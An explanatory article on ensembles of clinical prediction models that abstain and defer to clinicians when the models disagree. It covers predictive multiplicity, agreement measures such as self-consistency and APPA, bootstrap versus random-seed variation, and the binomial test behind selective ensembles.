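# Ensembles with abstention in clinical prediction: automating cases on which models agree and sending the rest to experts

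## What an ensemble with abstention does and why one model is not enough

An ensemble with abstention is a group of prediction models, all trained for the same task, that gives an answer only when enough of the models agree. Otherwise it abstains, and a human expert takes the case. In medicine the task is usually diagnosis (whether a patient has a disease) or prognosis (whether a patient will suffer some event later), and the expert is a radiologist, a pathologist or another clinician. Such a system could reduce clinicians' work by handling the clear cases. It could also keep a patient's treatment from depending on which of several equally good models the hospital happened to install.

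Suppose a hospital has three models for one kind of scan, all equally accurate on past patients. For a new patient, the first model predicts low risk, the second medium and the third high. The hospital monitors low-risk patients, admits medium-risk patients and sends high-risk patients to intensive care. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) use a case like this in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* to show the problem with relying on one model. If the hospital runs only the first model, it monitors the patient, and nobody learns that two equally accurate models rated the risk higher. If it runs all three and requires agreement, the system abstains and a clinician looks at the scan. The clinician may still get it wrong, but will know that the case is doubtful.

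### From a probability to an answer

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as age, blood tests or the pixels of an image, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event. This probability describes a group of people. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define it as the probability of the event among people who share the patient's values on the chosen predictors. With other predictors, the patient would belong to a different group and have a different risk. Most models don't report how uncertain their estimates are, and Riley, in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, wants this to change.

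A clinic needs a cut-off to act on a probability. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) give the example of a general practitioner who considers prescribing a statin once a patient's estimated risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. A prediction at or above the cut-off is positive, and one below it is negative. A false positive is a positive prediction for a patient without the disease, and a false negative is a negative prediction for a patient who has it.

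Lowering the cut-off produces fewer false negatives and more false positives, so its proper place depends on how bad each mistake is. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. For a patient with probability p, a yes has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and a no has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal at

p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

which is the cut-off that Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, derive from the two costs. A hospital that considers a missed ovarian cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral would therefore refer patients from 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, upwards. Barreñada and colleagues describe 10% as a common threshold for ovarian tumours.

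### Ten patients and three models

The remaining vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. The ten patients below are invented.

| Patient | Has the disease | Model A | Model B | Model C | System that requires all three to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (correct) |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (correct) |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | abstains |
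| 4 | no | no | yes | no | abstains |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | abstains |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | abstains |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no | no (wrong) |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no (correct) |
| 9 | no | no | no | no | no (correct) |
| 10 | no | no | no | no | no (correct) |

Each model is wrong about three patients, with two false negatives and one false positive. The models therefore score the same on any overall measure of correctness, but they disagree on four out of ten patients. Researchers call such disagreement between equally good models predictive multiplicity.

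The three models form the ensemble, and each is a member. Consensus is how far the members agree on a patient. It is three out of three for patient 1 and two out of three for patient 3. When consensus is incomplete, this system abstains and defers the patient, meaning it passes the case to a clinician. It answers for six of the ten patients, so its automation rate (also called coverage) is 60% and its abstention rate is 40%. One of the six answers is wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate among the answered cases, is 17%. Each model alone has an error rate of 30%, and so does a simple majority vote over all ten patients, which is wrong for patients 5, 6 and 7. The error rate is lower in this example only because the system declines to answer for four patients, who still need a diagnosis.

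Clinicians often want to know how far they can trust a positive or a negative answer. Both of the system's positive answers are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 100%. Three of its four negative answers are correct, so its negative predictive value (NPV) is 75%. The incorrect one, for patient 7, is a unanimous error, which counting votes cannot reveal because every member gives the same wrong answer.

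A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Model A predicts disease in four patients, three of whom have it. If it assigned each of the four a probability of 75%, it would be well calibrated for them. If it assigned each 95%, its answers and accuracy would stay the same, but its calibration would be poor. Well-calibrated models can still disagree. All three models could assign 75% to every patient they call positive and 33% to every patient they call negative, match the observed frequencies exactly, and still disagree about patients 3 to 6.

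### Wrong answers and arbitrary answers

People who build these systems have two aims that are easy to confuse. They want to avoid wrong answers, and also answers that depend on an arbitrary choice of model, such as a choice between models trained from different random starting numbers. Patient 7 gets a wrong answer whichever model the hospital installs, so that error is not arbitrary. Patient 3 gets the right answer if the hospital has installed model B, but that answer is arbitrary because model A was an equally defensible choice and would have missed the disease.

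Cooper and colleagues turned arbitrariness into a number. They trained 100 models on random resamples of a dataset about prison recidivism and compared the predictions for individual people. All 100 models agreed about one person, and for another they were so divided that picking a model amounted to tossing a coin. The measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models drawn at random agree. If B models give B₀ noes and B₁ yeses, its estimate is

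SC = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1)).

For patient 3 this gives 1 − (2 × 1 × 2) / (3 × 2), or one third, because only one of the three possible pairs of models, B and C, agrees. For patient 7 it gives 1, the highest possible score. The formula does not use the true diagnosis, so a case that every model classifies incorrectly scores as high as one that every model classifies correctly.

The same limit applies to formal guarantees. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) describe an ensemble that applies a statistical test to its members' votes and abstains when the vote is too close. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − α for a chosen α, the ensemble either abstains or returns the most common answer among all the models the same training procedure could produce, but that answer can still be wrong.

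Models can also agree on a prediction without being confident in it. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns the consistency of predictions, from uncertainty, which concerns confidence in them. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives a patient a 55% probability of the outcome, and the cut-off for a positive prediction is 50%. All the models predict positive, so the choice of model makes no difference. But if they are well calibrated, about 45 in every 100 such patients will get a false positive.

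Abstaining when models disagree therefore addresses arbitrary answers directly, but it addresses wrong answers only to the extent that models disagree on the cases they get wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 medical imaging models and found that disagreement and error often occur together, though all the models in a set got some of the same chest X-rays wrong.

### How much hangs on the choice of model

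*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 techniques for predicting cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. The models performed similarly overall, but of the 223,815 patients whose risk was above 7.5% according to QRISK3, an established risk score, 57.8% would have fallen below 7.5% under another model. Part of this gap came from an ordinary mistake rather than an arbitrary choice of model. Some models treated patients who disappeared from the records as if they had stayed healthy, which lowered the estimated risks. A careful developer would rule those models out before choosing among the good ones.

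Riley and colleagues removed that complication by keeping the method fixed and varying only the sample. They used data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack and predicted death within 30 days. When they developed the model on 500 people, a patient whose original estimate was 20% received estimates from about 0 to 80% across models developed on resampled data. With the full dataset, that range shrank to between 15% and 25%. The small-sample model would still have looked acceptable in a publication, because its c-statistic was 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the model from the full data. The c-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk.

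The study by Barreñada and colleagues is evidence that larger datasets are not the whole remedy. They took 594 reasonable ways of building a model to tell malignant from benign ovarian tumours, varying the algorithm, the definition of measurements and the hospital that supplied the training patients. They trained each version separately on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models, and applied them all to the same 100 real patients with a cut-off of 10%.

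When only the sample varied and models were trained on 400 patients, on average 6% of them went against the majority decision for a patient (the maximum possible is 50%). Training on 10,000 patients, partly synthetic data, cut this to 1%. When everything varied, the figure was 12% with 400 patients and still 11% with 10,000. Average performance hardly changed. These percentages include differences between hospitals and measurement habits, so an ensemble that one hospital trains on its own data, varying only the random start, would show only part of this disagreement.

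### Where the method came from

Engineers first studied the reject option, which lets a model decline to answer, in machines that read characters. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 (cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, 2025) dealt with optimal character recognition and the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides rejections into those for ambiguity, where a case could plausibly belong to either class, and those for novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data.

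*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation that many good models can fit the same data to a 1989 statistics book by McCullagh and Nelder. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave it its usual name, the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman had noticed that slightly changing the training data for decision trees, or changing the starting weights for small neural networks, produced different models with about the same error rate.

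In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell used that variation in deep ensembles. They trained several neural networks on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and used the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

Medicine was slow to adopt either idea. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) pointed out that four of the most cited medical machine learning models since 2016 could not abstain. They argued that a medical model should be able to output "I don't know", as a physician does when asking a colleague about an unusual case.

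### Does an arbitrary diagnosis wrong the patient?

Lockfisch and colleagues think it arguably does. Patients have a right to informed consent, and it is hard to see how anyone can meaningfully consent to a decision whose grounds change from one equally valid model to the next. Patients also have a claim to consistent, evidence-based treatment. Ganesh and colleagues add that the matter weighs more in medicine than in hiring, because a job applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, while a medical decision is often made only once and has no equivalent alternative.

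In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman reject the general principle behind this complaint. They hold that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody unless some other right is at stake. Their main examples are employers and lenders, and they analyze an arbitrary decision as one that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A borrower who objects to such a decision is in effect asking the bank to pursue its profits more competently, which the bank does not owe the borrower. If an employer has promised to apply certain criteria, for example, ignoring them does wrong an applicant, but the wrong lies in breaking the promise.

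Medicine looks like an exception because clinicians have a duty of care that lenders do not. By the same reasoning, though, an arbitrary decision would be wrong because it fails the patient's interests, and the arbitrariness would be only a symptom. The patient's interests are probably a sounder basis for abstention than consistency. If three models are equally accurate as far as anyone can tell, choosing one over another makes no difference to the patient on average. But running only one model, and so never learning that the others disagree, may harm the patient if a clinician would do better on the disputed case. The argument from care therefore depends on whether clinicians do better on such cases, which has to be measured. The argument from consistency has its own difficulty, because clinicians differ among themselves and the answer after a deferral may depend on who is on duty.

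Barreñada and colleagues are also less troubled by arbitrariness than one might expect from their figures. They think a model's benefit to patients as a whole justifies using it, even if an equally useful model would treat a particular person differently, as long as clinicians discuss the uncertainty with patients and the model informs the decision without dictating it.

Creel and Hellman do worry about scale. When one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, makes decisions throughout a sector, the same people lose out everywhere. In medicine, the software would miss a patient's disease at one hospital and again at the next, so a second opinion would add nothing new. An ensemble does not prevent this if its models share the error. Creel and Hellman's preferred remedies include some deliberate randomness, which would spread mistakes over different people but would be hard to reconcile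 with a right to consistent treatment.

It is also unclear how often arbitrary predictions become arbitrary decisions. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models affect the final decisions people make. A clinician who treats a model's output as advice can overrule it, but a hospital removes that check when it automates the cases on which an ensemble agrees.

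## Training several models and finding the patients on whom they differ

The models in an ensemble can disagree only because of what the developer allowed to vary between them, so the developer has to choose those differences before comparing their predictions.

### What to vary

Two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes, and no model can remove that uncertainty. An ensemble can reveal uncertainty about the model itself, which Barreñada and colleagues divide into three parts. Estimation uncertainty arises because a different sample of patients from the same population would have produced a slightly different model. Model uncertainty comes from the developer's choices, such as which algorithm to use. Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals take measurements differently and treat different patients. Chance also affects the training of neural networks, because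 their starting weights and the order of the training examples depend on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator.

| What differs between members | What their disagreement shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Whether the answer depends on chance during training | One full training run per member |
| Sample of training patients | Whether other patients from the same population would have led to another answer | One training run per member, each with fewer distinct patients |
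| Algorithm or network architecture | Whether the answer depends on the developer's choice of method | Separate tuning and calibration for each method |
| Hospital, or definition of a measurement | Whether the answer depends on where and how staff recorded the data | Data from other hospitals, or the same data coded in several ways |
| Type of input | How the estimate changes with the information available | Every patient needs every input |

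However the models differ, the hospital also has to run all of them for every patient, unless the developer distils the ensemble into one model that imitates it.

In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, a larger dataset mainly reduced estimation uncertainty. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks spanned 4 percentage points on average when only the training sample varied, but 39 points when the algorithm, the measurement definitions and the hospital varied too.

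Disagreement between models with different inputs has to be interpreted separately, because a patient's risk depends on which predictors are used. A model that uses only blood tests can estimate a risk of 10%, and one that also uses a scan can estimate 40%, without either being wrong. The scan may contain information that the blood tests lack, in which case it is better to trust the model that uses it. Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors throughout, so their figures don't include disagreement caused by different inputs.

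### Resampling the patients

The bootstrap is the standard tool for risk models built on tables of patient data. The developer draws patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% never appear. The developer then repeats every step of model building on the new sample, including any predictor selection and tuning, and applies the resulting model to the original patients.

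Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend developing at least 200 bootstrap models. Each patient then has one risk estimate from the original model and at least 200 from the bootstrap models, and their spread shows how much the estimate depends on the particular sample. Riley and Collins designed the procedure to check a single model, which the hospital would then use on its own. The bootstrap models could also serve as an ensemble, but the recommended minimum of 200 is for the check, not for an ensemble.

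A test of the procedure used the heart-attack data described earlier and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. With seven predictors and the full dataset, the bootstrap models' predictions differed from the original model's by an average of 0.27 percentage points. With only 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 3 percentage points.

Models can still differ widely on individual patients when the training sample meets the usual size requirement. By the formulas of Riley and Collins, 752 patients were enough to limit overfitting and to estimate the overall risk precisely. But with that sample size, the predicted risk for a patient whose original risk was 40% still ranged from about 20% to 60%. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* reports that with 456 patients, calibration curves looked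 fairly stable, but the plausible risks for some individuals ranged from about 0 to 100%.

How much the models differ also depends on the method and its settings. Riley and Collins fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the 752 patients. With the software's default settings, the average difference was 4.7 points, and a patient with an estimated risk of 10% could get anything from 0 to 50%. Limiting each tree to three levels reduced the average to 1.9 points, the same as for a penalized regression. When they held back 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest, the average rose to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients remained for training. An ensemble of forests with default settings would therefore send many patients to clinicians because of poor modelling rather than because their cases are hard.

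A wide spread in estimated risk does not always change what the clinic does. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026), a child with an original risk of 20% had bootstrap estimates between 10% and 30%. The cut-off for high risk was 8%, so nearly all the models put the child in the high-risk group.

### Changing only the seed

A logistic regression has one best solution for a given dataset, which a standard solver finds whatever the seed, but a neural network has many about equally good solutions, and the seed affects which one training reaches. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the variation from changing the seed with the variation from resampling the training data. They refitted each of several models 100 times, either on new training samples or on one fixed sample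 with new seeds, and applied them all to the same 10,000 test cases.

The clearest numbers come from their simulated patients, whose true risks are known. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, this is how widely the central 95% of estimates spread, in percentage points:

| Model | 500 training patients: new samples | 500: new seeds only | 5,000: new samples | 5,000: new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
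| Logistic regression, standard solver | 26 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic training | 24 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49 | 14 | 15 | 9 |

All these models had nearly the same accuracy. Miller and Blume conclude that changing only the random seed can cause variation comparable to that from resampling the whole dataset. In the simulation, this was roughly true with 5,000 patients but not with 500, where changing the seed produced less than a third of the network's spread.

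Their second measure is the flip rate, the probability that two refitted models put a patient on opposite sides of the cut-off. It equals one minus self-consistency, as Cooper and colleagues define it. For the same patients and the two-layer network, the flip rate was 40% with new samples of 500 training patients and 6% with new seeds. With 5,000 training patients, the rates were 16% and 7%.

The middle row of the table shows that simple models can also vary between seeds. Stochastic training adjusts the weights after small random batches of patients. When trained this way on 5,000 patients, a logistic regression with six parameters varied more between seeds than the network with 33,841. Since a logistic regression has only one best solution, the runs must have stopped at different distances from it. Some disagreement between seeds therefore comes from unfinished training, and developers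 should try to remove it before treating disagreement as information about patients.

Miller and Blume also used the heart-attack data, where the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, but mostly for high-risk patients. The decision cut-off was a predicted risk of about 7%, so much of that variation did not change any decisions.

Lockfisch and colleagues prefer varying the random seed to bootstrapping for deep learning. They argue that training 200 networks takes a lot of computation and that networks already contain enough randomness. They also cite Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, who found that networks trained on the full dataset performed better than networks trained on bootstrap samples. Leaving out data matters most for rare diseases. If a dataset contains 30 patients with a rare condition, a bootstrap sample leaves out about 11 of them on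 average.

The comparison of computing requirements is a little unfair, because nobody has to deploy 200 members, and 200 logistic regressions take little compute to fit. The stronger argument for seeds is that each member learns from every patient. But with 500 patients, an ensemble of seeds would have missed most of the disagreement that training on another sample would have caused. Bootstrapping is practical for a small table of patient data and reveals more of this disagreement. Seeds are the practical choice for a large imaging network, but agreement among models that differ only in their seeds should count for less.

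### Mixing algorithms

A developer can also train different kinds of model on the same patients. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, did so with 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression, a ridge regression (which penalizes large weights), a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. All five used the same six predictors, and their c-statistics were between 0.81 and 0.84.

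For one patient, the five estimated risks were 0%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 2.8% and 10%. The cut-off in this study was 2% because a missed clot can kill. Whether this patient counted as positive therefore depended on the choice of algorithm. For another patient, the estimates ran from 3% to 37%, but all were above the cut-off.

Some of this came from poor calibration in the forest and the support vector machine, whose predictions matched the observed frequencies badly. The ordinary regression and the network were both well calibrated and had c-statistics of 0.84, but at the cut-off the regression identified 98% of the patients who had a clot and the network only 82%.

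These five models would make a poor ensemble as they stand. The ridge regression and the support vector machine put every patient above the 2% cut-off, so if the hospital required all five models to agree, the system could never give the negative answers that would spare patients further tests. Models of different kinds need to be calibrated near the cut-off before their votes are comparable. But they can reveal when a prediction depends on the method, which training a single method with different random seeds cannot do. Similarly, outside medicine, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* that forecasting models with nearly equal accuracy could predict changes in opposite directions.

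### Fifty models for each kind of image

The most detailed study of seeds in medical imaging is the one by Lockfisch and colleagues. They used five datasets and four network architectures: ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, GC ViT and ResNet50. The datasets differ greatly in size:

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 78 | 156 | 2 classes |
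| Blood cells | 11,959 | 1,712 | 3,421 | 8 classes |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 2,392 | 8,825 | 11 classes |
| OCT (scans of the retina) | 97,477 | 10,832 | 1,000 | 4 classes |
| Chest X-ray | 223,414 | 234 | 500 | yes or no for 5 findings |

Every network had already learned general image features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers replaced its last layer, which turns those features into an answer, with one that had random weights, and then trained the whole network on the medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of dataset and architecture, changing only the new layer's initial random weights. This gave 1,000 models, and they trained another 500 to study the effect of model size. The disagreement they found therefore probably underestimates what varying other defensible choices would produce.

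A developer would normally score the 50 models on the validation images, held back for this purpose, and install the one with the highest score. To find out whether the scores justify this choice, Lockfisch and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true error rates compatible with an observed number of errors, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. They took the best of the 50 models as a reference and looked for the error rate at which another model's 95% interval would no longer overlap with the reference's.

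On breast ultrasound, the best ResNet50 model made 15 errors on the 156 test images, or 9.6%. Another model had to make 34 errors, or 21.8%, before its interval no longer overlapped with the best model's. Of the 1,000 models, only two were distinguishable from the best of their group, both ConvNeXt models for abdominal CT. Models that did well on the validation images often did poorly on the test images, and vice versa. The model on which the researchers had tuned the learning rate did not stand out from the others.

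This shows that the validation scores could not identify a best model, but the models may still have differed in quality. The test could not separate an error rate of 10% from one of 20%, which reflects the small sample of 156 images as much as the models themselves. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing intervals in this way is conservative and can miss real differences.

McNemar's test is stricter because it compares two models on the same patients and ignores those on whom both are right or both are wrong. Suppose model A makes 120 errors on 1,000 scans and model B makes 100, with 80 errors in common. Their Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap. But A alone is wrong on 40 scans and B alone on 20, and McNemar's statistic is

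(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7,

which exceeds 3.84, the usual limit for significance at the 5% level. The test therefore finds a difference that the intervals hide.

This test could not distinguish the first model, the one with the tuned learning rate, from 61% to 100% of the other 49 models on the validation images, depending on the combination. For some datasets, fewer models were indistinguishable from the best model. For abdominal CT with ConvNeXt, only 8 of the other 49 were indistinguishable from it on the validation images, and 6 on the test images. Picking the best of 50 after seeing the results exaggerates such differences, but some seeds probably did produce worse models there. In every combination, at least one other model was indistinguishable from the best.

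Someone building an ensemble should compare candidate models patient by patient and drop those that are clearly worse. Otherwise, some disagreement will come from a weak model rather than a difficult case.

Average scores across seeds do not show whether the same patients get the same answers. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three further seeds. For two of them, the average score had a standard deviation of at most 0.001, but the answers for individual patients could still have differed between seeds. A single run can also overstate a model's performance. Another of the four, CheXWorld, scored 0.616 with the original seed (on the scale of the c-statistic) but averaged 0.579 over the new ones.

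### Measuring agreement on one patient

Lockfisch and colleagues score each patient with what they call adjusted pairwise prediction agreement (APPA). It starts from the same quantity as the self-consistency of Cooper and colleagues, here for any number of classes. If M models choose among K classes, and n_c of them choose class c, the probability that two of them agree is

PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

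The lowest possible value of PPA depends on M and K, because some models must coincide when there are more models than classes. The lowest value occurs when the votes are spread as evenly as possible. Write q for M/K rounded down and r for the remainder. Then r classes receive q + 1 votes, the other K − r classes receive q votes, and

PPA_min = [(K − r)·q(q − 1) + r·(q + 1)q] / (M(M − 1)).

APPA rescales the agreement so that 0 means the most even split and 1 means unanimity:

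APPA = (PPA − PPA_min) / (1 − PPA_min).

If 40 of 50 models vote for disease and 10 vote against, the agreement is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 0.673. The most even split, 25 to 25, gives 0.490. APPA is therefore (0.673 − 0.490) / (1 − 0.490) = 0.36. On this scale, 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity, so a majority of 80% is closer to an even split than to unanimity.

The researchers call a prediction unstable if its APPA is below 1, meaning that at least one of the 50 models disagrees with the others. By that standard, predictions were unstable for 1.2% of blood cell images with ConvNeXt and 50% of breast ultrasound images with EfficientNetB2. A 49-to-1 split counts as unstable, although its APPA is 0.92. The share of unstable predictions can rise but not fall as the developer trains more models, because any added model may disagree with the rest.

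The average disagreement between two models does not grow in that way. It was 0.4% for the blood cells and 10.6% for the breast ultrasound. Half of the ultrasound patients could have received a different answer from some model in the set, but swapping one randomly chosen model for another would have changed the answer for about one patient in ten.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, use the term "ambiguity" for a similar measure, the share of people who receive conflicting predictions. They proved that m models with an error rate of ε each can reach an ambiguity of mε, up to 100%. For example, if ten models were each wrong on a different tenth of the patients, they would disagree on every patient.

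Real models usually overlap much more. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that this overlap matters more than the number of good models, and that actual disagreement may be far below the worst case. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, 2026) recommends that providers report a conflict ratio for each person, and argues that this could help them comply with the EU AI Act's accuracy rules.

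Developers should measure disagreement on the finished models, because a late correction can increase it. Long and colleagues trained random forests with different seeds to predict student performance, and the forests mostly agreed. After a correction that made error rates more equal between groups, the predictions for 20% of the students were close to a coin toss, though accuracy had fallen only slightly.

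### Whether larger models disagree less

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that greater complexity can increase disagreement between versions of a model, because a larger network can learn more complicated rules. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 EfficientNet-B0 models (5.3 million parameters) and 50 EfficientNet-B4 models (19.5 million) on each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy of B0 | Accuracy of B4 | Change in share of images on which all 50 models agree |
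|---|---|---|---|
| OCT | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |
| Chest X-ray | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |

Where the larger network was much more accurate, its versions also agreed more. On abdominal CT, though, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the share of unanimous images fell slightly, which contradicts the researchers' claim that disagreement consistently falls when larger networks improve accuracy.

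By contrast, Miller and Blume found more disagreement in the more flexible models, but they simulated their outcomes from a logistic regression, so a network's flexibility could do little to improve its predictions. Both results fit the rule of accepting a more complex model only if it is clearly more accurate, and then measuring disagreement again.

The cases on which models disagree can change even when the share of disagreements barely does. On chest X-rays, the share of unanimous predictions changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 5.2% of the cases switched between unanimous and disputed. A hospital that updates its models will therefore send different patients to experts, including some whom the old models had classified unanimously and correctly.

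### What disagreement reveals about error

Counting disagreements requires no diagnoses, so a hospital could do it on last week's scans. The count would be much more useful if it also showed how often the models are wrong. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of patients can disagree on anything from 0%, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if their errors never coincide. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong, which would be 10% in this example. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on one dataset with different seeds, and proved conditions under which the two rates must match.

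The condition is that the votes are well calibrated. Take all the patients for whom 80% of the models that a training procedure could produce would vote "disease". The votes are calibrated if 80% of these patients have the disease. Now compare two calculations for 100 such patients:

- **Disagreement.** Two random models differ if one votes "disease" and the other does not. The probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
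- **Error.** A random model misses the disease with probability 0.2 in the 80 patients who have it, and wrongly reports it with probability 0.8 in the 20 who do not. That makes 16 + 16 = 32 errors, or 0.32.

For patients with a vote share of q, disagreement and error both equal 2q(1 − q). Since this holds for every vote share, the two are also equal over all patients. If the votes are not perfectly calibrated, disagreement and error differ by at most a measure of the miscalibration.

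Jiang and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When two networks differed in both training data and starting weights, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. When the networks shared training data and differed only in starting weights, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement was 30.7%, so disagreement slightly underestimated the error.

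The result holds only on average over many patients. It also requires calibrated vote shares, which calibrated probabilities from the individual members do not guarantee. Most importantly, the vote shares must be calibrated for the patients in question. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that this makes the method circular, because checking calibration on new patients requires their diagnoses, which the method was meant to do without. They also found that ensembles become less well calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when a hospital would most want a reliable estimate.

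A developer also cannot assume that a medical model's calibration will be stable across random seeds. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical models that combine images and text, using three seeds for each. Calibration error hardly changed between seeds for some models, but for one based on MedCLIP it had a standard deviation of 2.49 percentage points.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite the equality as holding for networks like theirs, but their own results fit it only in places. These are the figures for EfficientNetB2:

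| Dataset | Error rate | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| OCT | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Chest X-ray | at least 16.4% | 2.7% |

The error rates are averages over the 50 models, except for chest X-rays, where 16.4% is the best model's error rate. Disagreement was lower than error in every dataset. It would have been a fair estimate of error on breast ultrasound. On chest X-rays, where the models shared many errors, a hospital that used disagreement to estimate error would have expected about 3 wrong answers in 100 and received at least 16. To measure its error rate, a hospital needs reliable diagnoses for a sample of its own patients, including patients on whom all the models agree.

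## Choosing how many models must agree

After the members vote on a patient, the system needs a rule for when to answer and when to abstain. This rule also determines whether the system answers for more or fewer patients when a hospital adds members.

### Three ways to count votes

The simplest rule is unanimity, as in the example with ten patients.

Under a fixed-majority rule, the system answers only if the most common answer reaches a threshold that the developer sets in advance, such as 80% of the votes. With a threshold just above half, this is an ordinary majority vote, which never abstains when an odd number of members choose between two answers. Cooper and colleagues instead set a minimum self-consistency, which is the probability that two members agree. With 100 members and two possible answers, a minimum of 0.75 requires at least 86 matching votes. Frohnapfel recommends the conflict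 ratio, which is the share of members in the minority, so a maximum of 0.2 is the same as a threshold of 80%.

The third rule is the binomial test of Black and colleagues, whose bar depends on the number of votes. It works as follows:

1. Collect one answer from each member and count the votes.
2. Take the two most common answers, with n_A and n_B votes, and ignore any others.
3. Calculate p, the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly.
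4. If p is no greater than a chosen level α, usually 5%, return the most common answer. Otherwise abstain.

Write n for n_A + n_B, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k items out of n. Unless the vote is tied,

p = 2 × [C(n, n_A) + C(n, n_A + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ.

If ten models split 9–1, p = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.021, and the system answers. If they split 8–2, p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.109, and it abstains. The system would answer in both cases if it required 80% agreement, and in neither if it required unanimity.

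### What the test guarantees

Black and colleagues call an ensemble with this rule a selective ensemble. Their theorem concerns the answer that models from one training procedure would give most often for a patient x, if the developer could train as many as he liked. Call this answer g(x). For every patient,

Pr(the ensemble answers, and its answer is not g(x)) ≤ α.

The probability is over the randomness in training. If 1,000 hospitals each trained an ensemble by the same procedure and used the 5% level, on average at most 50 would give this patient an answer other than g(x), and the rest would return g(x) or abstain.

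That answer can still be wrong. Suppose 95% of the models the procedure can produce miss a certain small tumour. An ensemble of twenty would then almost always pass the test and report no tumour, in line with the theorem. Adding more models would make this wrong report even more likely.

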